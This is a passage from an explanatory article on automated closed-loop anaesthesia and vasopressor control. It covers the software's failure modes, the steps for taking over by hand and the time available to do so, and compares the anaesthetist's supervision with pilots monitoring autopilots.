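| Alarm limits and takeover triggers | BIS alarm set at 30 and 60; take over if the signal stays poor for two minutes |
| Starting point for manual control | Pump rates that suit this patient now, and the time of the last rocuronium dose |
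| What happens next | Patient to be turned on their side in 20 minutes |

The newcomer should then do a full scan and predict aloud what each dose will do over the next few minutes, while the outgoing anaesthetist stays until it is clear whether the prediction is roughly right. If it is wrong, either the handover left something out or the machine is doing something odd, and both people are still there to find out which. They should finish by saying clearly who is now responsible. Handovers are best avoided around the incision, changes of position, heavy bleeding and waking, when the newcomer would have no steady trend to learn from.

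If the only available colleague hasn't trained on the system, the outgoing anaesthetist should switch to manual mode before handing over and stay until the patient has been steady for about ten minutes. The colleague then takes over an ordinary anaesthetic, and the person who understands the machine is present for the riskiest part of the change.

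## Recognising a failure and taking over by hand

To take over from an automated system, an anaesthetist has to notice that something is wrong, keep the patient safe, and start setting doses that the software may have been setting for hours. The difficulty depends largely on how the failure shows. Some failures set off an alarm, while others leave the display looking normal. Sometimes the machine is working as designed but responding to the wrong problem.

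### Failures that set off an alarm

Nihon Kohden gave PMDA a list of the faults it expected in AsisTIVA. The software can lose contact with the patient monitors or the pumps, and the software or its computer can crash. AsisTIVA displays a warning when one of these faults occurs, although it may be unable to if the computer has frozen completely. If a pump or monitor breaks down, the alarm comes from that device, so the anaesthetist has to identify which device is sounding.

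The company instructs anaesthetists to follow the message on the screen first, and to stop automatic mode if that doesn't restore normal control. If AsisTIVA itself has failed, the anaesthetist should leave it alone and run the pumps by hand. The pumps and monitors have their own screens, so the basic information stays visible if AsisTIVA crashes. Staff should also find out beforehand whether a pump that loses contact stops or carries on at its last rate. If it stops, the patient may start to wake, and if it carries on, nothing is adjusting the dose.

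In a trial by Matsuki, Mizuta and colleagues (2025), reported in *The Development of an Automated Fluid Infusion Management System to Prevent Hypotension*, AsisTIVA ran the anaesthetic for all 79 patients while the investigators tested a separate device for fluids and blood pressure. They recorded three malfunctions, all of which interfered with the rocuronium. In one, the pump detected a blockage and sounded an alert. Its motor then ran backwards, presumably to relieve the pressure, and this wiped the running total of the dose and stopped automatic delivery. The operation was nearly over, so the patient needed no more rocuronium. If this had happened earlier, the anaesthetist would have wanted that total, which is a good reason to write doses down at intervals.

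None of the three malfunctions harmed a patient or came from a defect in the device on trial. Three in 79 is about 4%, though with so few cases the true rate could be between 1% and 11%. The approval trial found none in 60, but that difference could easily be due to chance. It may also reflect how investigators define a malfunction, since one team might count a badly placed electrode while another treats it as a user's mistake.

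### Failures with no alarm

In the second malfunction, propofol flowed backwards and stopped the rocuronium from reaching the patient. The syringe kept moving, so the pump appeared to be delivering the drug. The team could tell something was wrong only because the patient's muscles didn't stay relaxed. In the third, someone had put the twitch electrode in the wrong place, and the first sign of trouble was that the patient moved.

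A propofol line that slips out of the vein is more dangerous. The pump's pressure alarm detects a blocked line, but it may miss this failure because fluid running onto the floor or under loose skin may meet little resistance. As the patient gets less propofol, BIS rises, so the software raises its target and the pump sends more propofol to the wrong place. The estimated concentration on the screen rises while the actual concentration in the patient falls.

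More propofol normally lowers BIS. If BIS and the estimated propofol concentration are both rising, either the surgeon is doing something painful or the drug isn't reaching the patient. The anaesthetist should check the line first, because that takes a few seconds and missing a leak has worse consequences than missing a painful stimulus.

The swapped remifentanil and rocuronium pumps in the approval trial were another silent failure. Such a swap can weaken a patient who is still awake, and it can also cause an opioid overdose. After the patient falls asleep, the system gives 0.6 milligrams of rocuronium per kilogram, or 3.6 millilitres for a 60-kilogram patient. If that syringe holds remifentanil, the patient gets 360 micrograms at once, six times the largest single dose on the Japanese label. The heart could slow sharply and the blood pressure collapse.

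An awake patient who is getting rocuronium by mistake might complain of heavy eyelids, double vision or trouble breathing, and anaesthetists should take any of these seriously once a pump is running. They should stop both pumps, help the patient breathe with a mask, and make the patient unconscious if the weakness is severe. Sugammadex, the usual antidote, can then reverse the rocuronium.

PMDA describes the swap, while Nagata and colleagues say only that one patient in the automatic group "was discontinued during surgery". Both accounts leave 59 patients in the analysis, so they almost certainly describe the same patient. Someone who read only the journal article wouldn't learn that the exclusion followed a drug error. The statement that the trial had no malfunctions is still correct, because the pumps followed the software's commands, but a department that counts only equipment malfunctions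 will miss errors like this.

BIS can read falsely high or falsely low. Electrical activity from the forehead muscles and interference from the surgeon's electrical cutting tools can both raise it. Because AsisTIVA raises the propofol target when the signal is poor, prolonged interference can leave a patient too deeply anaesthetised, and the first clue may be a falling blood pressure. Muscle relaxants can lower BIS. Peter Schuller and colleagues (2015) gave them to awake volunteers and saw BIS fall into the range usually taken to mean surgical anaesthesia. When BIS doesn't match the other signs, the anaesthetist should check the raw brainwave trace and the muscle-activity reading, which many BIS monitors can display, before trusting the number.

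### How a sensor error becomes a dosing error

The clearest analysis of bad readings comes from work on systems that control blood pressure by giving a vasopressor, a drug that raises the pressure, usually by tightening the blood vessels. Research groups have tested these systems in operating theatres and intensive care. In *Monitoring Inputs, Control Architectures, and Failure Modes in Closed-Loop Vasopressor Systems*, Felippe, Dias and colleagues (2026) trace faults from the sensor to the pump and divide bad data into artefacts, drift and delay.

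An artefact is a brief false reading, such as a spike when somebody knocks the line. *Synthetic biomedical data generation in support of In Silico Clinical Trials* notes that clinical staff may recognise and ignore such a reading, but a controller without a suitable check will accept it and may change the treatment. Even a harmless artefact can make a loop unusable. In an early system that relied on an arm cuff, staff had to interrupt automatic control in 7 of 60 patients because monitoring failed, mostly when patients shivered.

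Drift is harder to spot because the reading stays plausible. Suppose a patient in intensive care has a fluid-filled line in an artery, connected to a pressure sensor on a pole at heart height. A nurse raises the bed by 20 centimetres and forgets to move the sensor. The extra column of fluid adds roughly 0.74 mmHg per centimetre, so the reading is about 15 mmHg too high. If the target is an average pressure of 75, the controller reduces the vasopressor until the screen shows 75, when the patient's real pressure is about 60. A cuff on the arm would reveal the error in under a minute, so a cuff reading is worth taking whenever the bed or table moves.

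Delay makes a controller act on old information. Felippe and colleagues put the time from a change in pressure to an effective response at two to four minutes with a cuff and 10 to 30 seconds with an arterial line. If the signal drops out, some systems keep using the last good value. This is reasonable for a few seconds, but it becomes hazardous over several minutes because the display looks steady while the patient's condition changes. A department buying one of these systems should ask how long it will keep using an old reading.

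More sophisticated software doesn't necessarily perform better. A system called DIVA used readings from a finger sensor to treat low blood pressure during caesareans. Its successor, ADIVA, also sped up or slowed down each dose according to the trend in blood pressure. ADIVA's typical error was 13.1%, compared with 9.5% for DIVA. Felippe and colleagues attribute the larger error to the finger sensor, whose noisy signal produced false trends.

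Another problem appears when the pump reaches its maximum rate. Many controllers add up the error over time and use the total to set the dose. Suppose the pressure stays 10 mmHg below target for five minutes while the pump is running at its maximum rate. The total reaches 50 (10 × 5), although the pump cannot deliver any more drug. If the pressure then rises to 5 mmHg above target, the total takes ten minutes to return to zero and pushes the dose upwards throughout. Engineers call this integral windup and can prevent it by freezing the total while the pump is at its maximum rate.

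These faults have to be weighed against how well clinicians perform. Felippe and colleagues report that clinicians typically take more than two minutes to respond to low blood pressure. In trials with an arterial line, patients had low pressure less than 2% of the time under closed-loop control, compared with 12% to 26% under manual control. But *Closed-loop vasopressor systems for hemodynamic control in perioperative and critical care settings*, a systematic review, describes the trials as small, short and done in controlled conditions, which makes them poorly suited to discovering how a system fails.

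### Correct control of the wrong problem

A controller can endanger a patient even when its sensors and pumps are working well. If a patient bleeds internally, the blood pressure starts to drop and the controller gives more vasopressor. The pressure returns to target, but the patient keeps losing blood. *Development of a vasopressor control module for testing hemorrhagic shock resuscitation controllers* explains that successful treatment depends on quickly stopping the bleeding and then replacing the lost volume. Holding the pressure steady does neither, and it hides the drop that would usually prompt somebody to look for a cause.

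The table shows an invented patient whose blood pressure would fall by 1 mmHg a minute if the noradrenaline dose stayed the same. Each increase of 0.01 micrograms per kilogram per minute raises the pressure by 1 mmHg. The target is 70 mmHg, and the controller can't give more than 0.30 micrograms per kilogram per minute.

| Minutes of bleeding | Pressure with no drug | Noradrenaline dose | Pressure on the screen |
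|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65 | 0.05 | 70 |
| 5 | 60 | 0.10 | 70 |
| 15 | 50 | 0.20 | 70 |
| 25 | 40 | 0.30 (limit) | 70 |
| 30 | 35 | 0.30 | 65 |
| 35 | 30 | 0.30 | 60 |

If the dose had stayed at 0.05, the pressure would have reached 65 after five minutes. Under automatic control it takes 30 minutes, and by then the patient has lost far more blood and the machine can no longer compensate. But the dose has already doubled after five minutes, so an alarm on the dose would restore the early warning that the pressure reading no longer gives.

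Real patients are more complicated, and vasopressors may work less well as blood volume falls, but animal experiments support the basic point. *Does vasopressor therapy have an indication in hemorrhagic shock?* reports that vasopressors given early can bring blood pressure, blood flow and other signs of blood volume back to nearly normal. In an experiment by Hinder and colleagues, animals with this "masked hypovolemia" developed severe kidney damage and widespread death of heart cells. They had also received a bacterial toxin, so blood loss wasn't the only cause.

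A vasopressor can still be appropriate for a bleeding patient, but the danger is that the dose keeps rising and nobody asks why. In rats with uncontrolled bleeding, noradrenaline with fluid improved survival, though the highest dose raised the death rate. According to the review *Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Hemorrhagic Shock*, European guidelines recommend adding a vasopressor to fluids when low blood pressure threatens life, but there are no data on patients with haemorrhagic shock who received a vasopressor alone.

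People can mask bleeding too. In *Evaluation of a novel closed-loop fluid-administration system based on dynamic predictors*, 20 anaesthetists managed a computer-simulated haemorrhage, with or without a closed loop that gave fluid. The closed loop acted earlier and gave more fluid. Blood pressure did not differ between the groups, but the heart pumped less blood when the anaesthetists worked alone, with output falling from about 6.5 litres a minute to between 4.5 and 4.9. They also used more vasopressor than those helped by the closed loop. Blood pressure was thus a poor guide to blood flow whether a person or a machine was in control, and a controller that targets the right variable can reduce the problem.

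Designers can also require a clinician to take over before a machine's corrections mask too much of the underlying problem. In the trial by Matsuki and colleagues, a device gave 100 micrograms of phenylephrine, a vasopressor, whenever average blood pressure fell below 65 mmHg. After five consecutive doses without enough improvement, the anaesthetist had to take over. This happened in 5 of the 39 patients in the automatic group, none of whom came to harm. Because the cuff took a reading every 2.5 minutes, five low readings span at least ten minutes. That delay was tolerable in fairly healthy patients whom the investigators expected to lose less than a litre of blood, but it would be far too long for a patient with a torn artery.

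### The takeover, step by step

PMDA says an anaesthetist must be able to recognise that automatic mode can't manage the patient, understand the doses it has been giving, and switch to manual mode. In practice this takes seven steps, some of which an anaesthetist with help can do at the same time.

1. Notice the mismatch and say it aloud. "BIS and propofol are both going up" is enough to get a colleague looking at the line.
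2. Keep the patient oxygenated. Check the chest movement, exhaled carbon dioxide and blood oxygen before touching the pumps. If the ventilator or breathing tube has failed, ventilate by hand or replace the tube, and call for help.
3. Decide whether to stop automatic mode, and for which drugs. If BIS is wrong, switch propofol and remifentanil to manual; rocuronium can stay automatic. If the patient is bleeding and the propofol loop is working, automatic control may be useful for a few minutes while the anaesthetist gives blood.
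4. Read the current pump rates and estimated concentrations, and the values from before the trouble began. Note them down before switching anything off.
5. Set manual rates, starting from the last ones that suited the patient.
6. Find the cause. Follow each drug from the syringe to the vein, and each signal from the skin to the screen.
7. Decide whether to return to automatic mode.

The latest values may be the worst ones to copy in the fourth step. Suppose the propofol pump ran at 30 millilitres an hour for most of the case, then climbed to 55 after the line came out. An anaesthetist who repairs the line and continues at 55 will give nearly twice what the patient needs. The screen's trend display helps because it shows when the rise began.

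Without a trustworthy record, the clinician can fall back on the starting rates on the Japanese drug labels. The volumes below are for the drug strengths that AsisTIVA uses. Elderly or frail patients may need much less propofol.

| Drug | Label rate for maintenance | Pump rate for a 60 kg patient |
|---|---|---|
| Propofol | 4 to 10 mg/kg/hour | 24 to 60 mL/hour |
| Remifentanil | 0.25 micrograms/kg/minute | 9 mL/hour |
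| Rocuronium | 7 micrograms/kg/minute | 2.5 mL/hour |

AsisTIVA has a manual function, which is the simpler choice when only the BIS signal has failed. After a crash, the anaesthetist has to use the controls on the pumps. Some pumps can also aim for a target concentration, but a pump that starts a new calculation during a takeover does not account for the propofol already in the patient, so it begins with a loading dose. For a target of 3.0 micrograms per millilitre in a 60-kilogram patient, the standard Marsh model gives a loading dose of about 40 milligrams. In a patient already at 3.0, that dose would briefly double the level in the blood. A fixed rate is safer until the patient has settled.

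If propofol has stopped reaching the patient, the anaesthetist's first priority is oxygen, followed immediately by restoring unconsciousness. The anaesthetist can give propofol through a second cannula or turn on an inhaled anaesthetic, if the patient can safely have one. Either is quicker than placing a new cannula under the drapes. However, the anaesthetist then has to judge the dose, and someone who rarely gives these drugs by hand may be out of practice.

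After a line failure, returning to automatic mode may be unsafe even once the line works again. During the failure, AsisTIVA keeps updating the patient's propofol curve, pairing high estimated concentrations with a high BIS, as if the patient had become resistant to propofol. The loop could then overdose the patient until new readings correct the curve. The anaesthetist should stay in manual mode until the cause is clear and BIS has responded normally to propofol for about ten minutes, and then watch the new target closely. If the cause remains unknown, it is better to finish the case by hand. Matsuki and colleagues were stricter with their fluid and blood-pressure device and never let anyone turn automatic control back on.

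### How much time there is

A simple calculation shows how fast a propofol line failure can become urgent. Assume that delivery stops completely, the effect-site concentration starts at 3.0 micrograms per millilitre, and it halves every six minutes. After *t* minutes it is

C = 3.0 × (½)^(t/6)

and the time taken to fall to 2.0 is 6 × log₂(3.0 / 2.0), or about 3.5 minutes. Suppose 2.0 is the level below which this patient might wake. The anaesthetist then has 210 seconds, which might go as follows.

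| Stage | Time taken | Total elapsed | Concentration by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS catches up with the patient | 60 seconds | 60 seconds | 2.7 |
| The alarm's built-in delay runs out | 60 seconds | 120 seconds | 2.4 |
| The anaesthetist notices | 30 seconds | 150 seconds | 2.2 |
| The anaesthetist works out the cause | 60 seconds | 210 seconds | 2.0 |

By the time the anaesthetist understands the problem, there is no time left to fix it.

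The six-minute figure is an assumption, but it can be checked against published pharmacology. AsisTIVA uses the Marsh model for propofol, which divides the body into a central compartment, which includes the blood, and two groups of tissues that absorb the drug and later release it. After a long infusion the tissues hold more propofol, so the level falls more slowly once the pump stops. The time also depends on how quickly the drug level in the brain follows the level in the blood. Researchers have paired the model with two very different rates for this, 1.2 and 0.26 per minute. The table gives the time to fall from 3.0 to 2.0 in each case, assuming a steady level beforehand.

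| Length of infusion before the failure | Fast link to the brain | Slow link to the brain |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 3.5 minutes | 6.4 minutes |
| 2.5 hours | 4.5 minutes | 7.8 minutes |

The original budget therefore fits a failure early in a case, with the fast link. Later in the case, the anaesthetist probably has an extra minute or more.

Waking times in the approval trial offer a rougher check. Patients in the automatic group opened their eyes an average of 9.4 minutes after the propofol stopped, with a standard deviation of 3.6 minutes. If the times followed a bell curve, about one patient in 20 would have woken within 3.5 minutes. The real share was probably smaller, because waking times usually have a long tail of slow wakers. But these patients woke to a voice after surgery, and a surgeon's knife is a much stronger stimulus.

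The patient is more likely to wake if remifentanil runs through the same failed line, because it wears off faster than propofol and a patient with less remifentanil needs more propofol to stay unconscious. Remifentanil levels typically halve in three or four minutes, so a propofol concentration of 2.0 might be too low now even if it was enough ten minutes earlier. The rocuronium wears off more slowly, so the patient could be awake and in pain but unable to move. A rising pulse and blood pressure may be the only outward signs.

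The budget is also too generous because it starts the monitor and alarm stages when the line fails, although BIS must first climb to the alarm limit. If a patient's BIS follows the curve 95 / (1 + (C / 2.85)²), which gives 45 at a concentration of 3.0, it wouldn't reach an alarm limit of 60 until the concentration had fallen to about 2.2, nearly three minutes after the failure. If the four stages began only then, the anaesthetist would identify the cause more than six minutes after the failure, at a concentration of about 1.45. Allowing 30 seconds to notice also looks optimistic, since residents in Loeb's study took about a minute to respond to an abnormal value.

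Looking directly at the line avoids most of this. If the anaesthetist sees a wet drape or a swollen arm 60 seconds after the failure and needs 15 seconds to understand it, the concentration is still 2.6, which leaves 135 seconds to act before it reaches 2.0. But a scan every five minutes would come before the alarm in only 40% of failures, because the alarm in the budget sounds after two minutes. The odds improve if the anaesthetist also checks the line after anything that might pull on it, such as a change in the patient's position or a surgeon leaning on the arm.

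### What studies of takeover have measured

Almost every number in that budget is an assumption or comes from a model, because researchers have rarely timed a takeover. No published simulator or clinical study seems to have made automated anaesthesia, ventilation or drug infusion fail on purpose and measured how quickly and safely clinicians took over. Felippe and colleagues say that studies of closed-loop vasopressors often describe the delay in taking over, the handling of alarms and the burden of overrides without measuring them. They want future trials to report how often and why clinicians override the machine, and how long each recovery takes.

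Existing trials mostly just count takeovers. Nagata and colleagues allowed for 5% of patients switching to manual control when they set their trial's sample size. Matsuki and colleagues reported that the five patients who were switched from their blood-pressure device came to no harm, but the anaesthetists followed a fixed rule for when to step in, so the trial provides little evidence of whether they would have noticed a problem unprompted. The simulated haemorrhage with 20 anaesthetists is the closest thing to an experiment, but nobody in it had to rescue a patient from a failing machine.

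## How the role compares with a pilot supervising an autopilot

Anaesthetists often call their automated systems autopilots. *Closed loop control of end tidal anesthetic concentration*, an article by anaesthetists, uses the word for a machine that holds the level of anaesthetic gas steady. The comparison is useful because airlines have spent half a century working out how people should watch a machine that rarely fails. But it misleads in places, mostly by making the anaesthetist's job look easier than it is.

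### What the autopilot does and what the crew does

An autopilot moves the aircraft's control surfaces to hold a direction, altitude or rate of climb, and an autothrottle sets the engine power to hold a speed. A flight management computer can supply the targets for both. The pilots enter the route as a list of points, some with a required altitude or speed, and the computer calculates how to meet those requirements.

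In *Thoughts in flight* (2014), the psychologists Stephen Casner of NASA and Jonathan Schooler of the University of California explain how this works for a descent. An aircraft at 39,000 feet that has to cross a certain point at 16,000 feet needs 11.5 minutes to descend at 2,000 feet a minute. If it covers 5.5 nautical miles a minute, it has to start down about 63 miles before the point. In vertical navigation mode, the computer does this calculation and manages the descent. In a simpler mode, the pilot estimates where to begin, dials in the new altitude and speed, and presses a button.

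The simpler autopilot mode resembles a pump that targets a drug concentration the anaesthetist has chosen. Vertical navigation is closer to AsisTIVA, which also works out the concentration. But instruments measure an aircraft's altitude far more reliably than BIS measures unconsciousness.

The crew's present division of labour goes back to a crash in 1972. The pilots of an Eastern Air Lines jet were so absorbed by a burned-out landing-gear light that they didn't notice the aircraft descending into the Florida Everglades. *Vigilance impossible* (Casner and Schooler, 2015) describes how airlines then gave one pilot the main responsibility for the controls and the other the job of keeping watch.

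Airlines used to call the second pilot the "pilot not flying". FAA's *AC 120-71A* (2003) used "pilot monitoring" instead, because accident data and studies of crews had shown how important that pilot's monitoring was. The current guidance is FAA's *Standard Operating Procedures and Pilot Monitoring Duties for Flight Deck Crewmembers* (2017). The pilot monitoring has to follow the aircraft's path and the state of its systems, call out any deviation, and intervene if necessary. The pilot flying remains responsible for the flight path even when the autopilot is on. US regulations also require monitoring by any airline pilot who is at the controls but not flying.

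Callouts let other people hear part of this duty being done. For instance, the pilot monitoring announces when the aircraft is nearing an assigned altitude, so silence gives the other pilot a reason to look. Cross-checks are similar. When air traffic control assigns a new altitude, one pilot dials it in and the other confirms the number before it takes effect. Some airlines teach this as a sequence: confirm, activate, monitor, intervene.

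The ASA's monitoring standard specifies what anaesthesia staff should evaluate but doesn't require them to say what they find aloud. An anaesthetist working alone can look at a BIS of 30 while thinking about something else, miss what it means and leave no sign of the mistake.

### How well pilots monitor

Casner and Schooler tested how reliably pilots made altitude callouts in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. Sixteen airline pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, acted as pilot monitoring during descents of about 16 minutes. They missed 35 of the 142 callouts they should have made, or 25%. Only one pilot made every callout.

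The pilots' performance didn't decline over the session, unlike in most laboratory studies of watching. They could rarely stare at the instruments for more than a few minutes because they also had to talk on the radio and operate equipment. These interruptions also led to missed callouts. Pilots made 82% of callouts when they were only monitoring, but 42% when they were doing something else when a callout was due.

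About every two minutes, Casner and Schooler also asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. In 36% of replies, the pilots said they weren't. During descents with a continuous series of altitudes to call, pilots had made 91% of the callouts due before they reported thinking about the flight, and 68% of those due before they reported mind-wandering. The pattern reversed in the busier airspace near the airport, where controllers assigned altitudes one at a time. There, pilots had made 70% of the callouts before on-task reports and 92% before reports of mind-wandering. The pilots seem to have waited for the gaps between altitudes to let their minds wander, much as anaesthesia staff wait for quiet periods to read.

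The most useful result for anaesthesia is that pilots reported off-task thoughts 21% of the time as pilot flying and 41% as pilot monitoring, although both roles mainly involved watching the same machine when the automation was at its highest level. Pilots may have stayed more focused as pilot flying because they felt responsible for the outcome. If so, anaesthetists who see themselves as giving the anaesthetic with a machine may stay more attentive than those who see themselves as watching the machine give it. Nobody seems to have tested this in an operating theatre.

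In the experiment, the other person in the cockpit worked for the researchers and offered no help, whereas a real colleague might have caught some of the missed callouts. A pilot may also have seen the altitude and forgotten to speak, so a missed callout doesn't necessarily mean a missed danger. UC Santa Barbara's *Mission Impossible?*, a summary for the public, says people are unlikely to get better at watching computers however carefully employers select and train them. That claim goes beyond the evidence, because the study didn't compare different kinds of selection or training.

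The earlier study, *Thoughts in flight*, found more benefit from automation. Eighteen 747-400 pilots flew a simulated arrival into New York, using as much automation as they liked, and each reported their thoughts eight times. In the more automated mode, thoughts about the immediate task fell from 50% to 27%, while thoughts about the wider flight, such as planning ahead, rose from 29% to 56%. The share of off-task thoughts hardly differed between the modes, but fell from 21% when the pilot was on course to meet the next altitude and speed to 7% when the pilot was about to miss them.

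This supports the hope that automation frees an anaesthetist to think about the patient, but it also shows that the freed attention can lapse when all seems well. In a closed-loop anaesthetic, vital signs can stay normal for several minutes while a propofol line leaks, so the anaesthetist may wrongly believe that all is well.

Pilots also miss changes in what the automation is doing. Nadine Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens (2007) tracked the eyes of 20 experienced 747-400 pilots during a one-hour simulated flight that included several difficult automation events. The pilots looked at basic readings such as speed and altitude much more than at the display showing which mode was active. They often didn't check that a mode they had selected was active, and often missed mode changes that the automation made itself. Sometimes they looked at the new mode without working out what it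 would make the aircraft do.

An anaesthetist could make that last mistake with AsisTIVA. The screen may correctly show propofol in automatic mode while a poor BIS signal has triggered the rule that raises the propofol target. The word "automatic" wouldn't reveal the change, so the anaesthetist has to know the rule and connect it with the poor signal.

### Air France 447 and Northwest 188

Official investigations of two flights show how a pilot's supervision of automation can fail. On the Air France flight, the automation stopped suddenly and the crew couldn't control the aircraft. On the Northwest flight, the automation worked properly, but the crew stopped paying attention.

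Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 with 228 people on board, was crossing the Atlantic at night on 1 June 2009. According to the 2012 final report by the BEA, France's air accident investigation bureau, ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot and autothrottle disconnected, and the flight controls lost some of their protection against a stall, in which the wings no longer produce enough lift. The captain had left the cockpit for a rest a few minutes earlier, so two co-pilots had to respond.

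The pilot flying raised the nose. The other co-pilot noticed the climb and told him to go down, but he corrected too little. In less than a minute the aircraft had left the range in which it could fly normally. It climbed to about 38,000 feet, stalled and fell. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected and couldn't work out what was happening. The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection, killing everyone on board.

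The aircraft could have survived the blocked probes if a pilot had kept the usual nose position and engine power until the airspeed readings returned, which most did within about a minute. BEA found that the co-pilots hadn't been trained to fly by hand at high altitude or to use the unreliable-airspeed procedure there. Anaesthetists face part of the same problem when they take over, because they have to set a safe rate at once without trusting the faulty reading. But they can often read a suitable rate from the trend display, and a wrong rate usually takes longer to do harm than a pilot's wrong movement of the controls.

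The alarms made the crew's task harder. The stall warning stopped when the measured airspeed became so low that the computers treated it as invalid. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning resumed. A BIS alarm that stops because the signal has become too poor to use could similarly mislead an anaesthetist.

Northwest flight 188 was flying from San Diego to Minneapolis on 21 October 2009 with 144 passengers. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the pilots had become distracted by a conversation about a new crew-scheduling system and had taken out their laptops to discuss it. They were out of radio contact for about an hour and 17 minutes and flew more than 100 miles past Minneapolis. They noticed their mistake only when a flight attendant called to ask when they would land. Nobody was hurt, and the FAA revoked both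 pilots' licences.

The autopilot had kept the aircraft level throughout. In smooth cruise with plenty of fuel, an airliner can often survive an hour's neglect. A surgical patient may not, because surgery keeps changing the patient's condition, and the ventilator, fluids and drugs may all need attention. The NTSB report is therefore stronger evidence of how long two professionals can lose track of their work than of how dangerous that would be in an operating theatre.

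The Northwest case also shows why two watchers don't simply double the protection. Suppose each pilot misses 25% of important changes. If their misses are independent, both will miss 0.25 × 0.25, or about 6%, which is one change in 16. Now suppose that something distracts both of them during 10% of the changes, so that both miss all of those. To keep each pilot's overall rate at 25%, each must miss one in six of the rest. The share that both miss is then

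0.10 + 0.90 × (1/6)² = 0.125

or one in eight. Each pilot is exactly as reliable as before, but the shared distraction has doubled the failures of the pair.

The same applies to an anaesthetist and an assistant who get drawn into one conversation. A third person might not help much either. Casner and Schooler cite a 2013 crash at San Francisco in which nobody noticed in time that the aircraft had become too slow, even though extra pilots were on board.

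### Where each job is harder

The table compares an anaesthetist supervising AsisTIVA with an airline pilot in a two-person crew. Hospitals and airlines vary, so it describes usual arrangements.

| Point | Anaesthetist | Airline pilot | Harder for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to respond | Often minutes, less if breathing fails | Seconds near the ground, often longer in cruise | Pilot |
| Predictability | Patients can differ twofold in the propofol they need | Aircraft of one type behave much alike | Anaesthetist |
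| Sensors | Usually one BIS sensor and one twitch monitor | Several sources for vital readings such as airspeed | Anaesthetist |
| Trained people | Often one, with an assistant | Two, with air traffic control listening | Anaesthetist |
| Recorded data | Vital signs, sometimes written by hand | Detailed flight data and cockpit sound | Anaesthetist |
| Recurrent testing | Appraisal, often with no simulator test | Simulator checks, every six months in Europe | Anaesthetist |
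| Rest rules | Vary by country and employer | Legal limits on flying hours and minimum rest | Anaesthetist |
| Who bears the danger | The patient | The pilot and everyone else on board | Unclear |

The pilot's clearest disadvantage is having less time to respond. Air France 447 left normal flight in under a minute, while a patient whose propofol line fails may take three and a half minutes or more to approach waking. The anaesthetist can also limit the problem by asking the surgeon to pause, ventilating by hand or switching to an inhaled anaesthetic, whereas a pilot can't stop the aircraft. But the anaesthetist's extra time depends on noticing the problem early, and some patients run short of oxygen quickly.

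The anaesthetist's clearest disadvantage is knowing less about the patient than a pilot knows about the aircraft. Manufacturers design and test each type of aircraft, and pilots train on it, so both the pilot and the autopilot's designers know how it handles before a flight. A patient may have an undiagnosed heart condition or an unusual response to a drug, so the anaesthetist spends the first few minutes of each anaesthetic partly finding out how that person responds.

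Several sensors can still fail together, as the three airspeed systems on Air France 447 did when ice reached all the probes. Redundancy helps most when the instruments fail for different reasons. The anaesthetist has only one BIS sensor, but can check it against blood pressure, pulse, sweating, movement and the cannula. These signs are less precise than a second sensor of the same kind, but electrical noise on the forehead won't corrupt all of them.

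Recorded data affect how well people can learn from the job, though they don't make it harder at the bedside. Search teams recovered Air France 447's recorders from the ocean floor almost two years after the crash, and BEA could then reconstruct the flight's last minutes second by second. Northwest 188's voice recorder held only the final 30 minutes, so it couldn't show what had happened during most of the radio silence. Some anaesthetists still write down readings every five minutes, and such a record could miss an entire manual takeover. *Closed loop control of end tidal anesthetic concentration* points out how odd it would be for an airline pilot to record the aircraft's readings this way.

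US rules limit pilots in a two-person airline crew to eight or nine hours of flying, depending on when their duty starts, and normally require at least ten hours of rest beforehand. Europe has comparable limits. Many countries also limit doctors' working hours, but usually by shift or weekly average rather than by time spent watching one patient. An airline can plan for a long flight by adding a pilot, but an operation expected to take three hours can take seven.

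Pilots may watch more carefully than clinicians because they would die in a crash too, but the crew of Northwest 188 faced that risk and still lost track of the flight. The number of passengers may matter more, because one crash can kill hundreds of people and attracts a public investigation. Anaesthetic deaths happen one patient at a time, so hospitals face less pressure to pay for the same training and recording.

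### Where the take-off and landing comparison fails

Anaesthetists often compare induction to take-off and waking to landing, with a quiet cruise between them. The comparison holds for workload, because at both ends of an anaesthetic the clinician has several things to do at once and mistakes soon have consequences. In Loeb's study, for example, residents responded more slowly to abnormal values during induction than later.

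The comparison is weaker for maintenance, the middle phase of an anaesthetic. An airliner in cruise is far from the ground and other aircraft, and the crew usually knows about bad weather ahead. During maintenance, a surgeon is cutting into the patient and may damage a large vessel in what had been the quietest hour of the case. An anaesthetist who treats this phase as cruise may relax just before the most dangerous event of the day.

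Flights and anaesthetics also differ in how they begin and end. An aircraft that is moving too fast to stop on the runway has to take off, but an anaesthetist who can't place a breathing tube can sometimes wake the patient. The relaxant may have to be reversed first, and an emergency operation may not allow the patient to be woken. The anaesthetist can also delay waking the patient by continuing the drugs, while a pilot waiting to land is using up fuel. Passengers are out of danger from the flight after landing, but a patient who has opened their eyes may still stop breathing half an hour later because of leftover opioid or muscle relaxant.

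A system could hold the bispectral index (BIS) perfectly throughout maintenance and still leave the anaesthetist with the hardest parts of the case. It would be like an autopilot that only worked in cruise, except that maintenance can turn into an emergency without warning.

### Should one pilot watch alone during cruise?

The aviation industry is debating whether two pilots are needed at the controls during cruise, the less demanding part of a flight. Airbus and Dassault have asked the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) to let one pilot rest during cruise while the other flies alone. Reuters' *European regulator rules out single-pilot flying by 2030* (2023) reported that both pilots would still be at the controls for take-off and landing, and that pilots with medical conditions or too little experience couldn't fly alone. The industry hoped the change would ease a shortage of pilots.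 An industry source told Reuters that an A350 adapted for the purpose would have extra automatic protection against fire and engine failure. According to Travel Tomorrow, Airbus has also argued that crews could organise their time and rest better.

A European pilot may already take a "controlled rest" of up to 45 minutes in the cockpit, followed by 20 minutes to wake up properly. The proposal would extend this to segments of two to two and a half hours, and might let two pilots fly a long route that now needs three.

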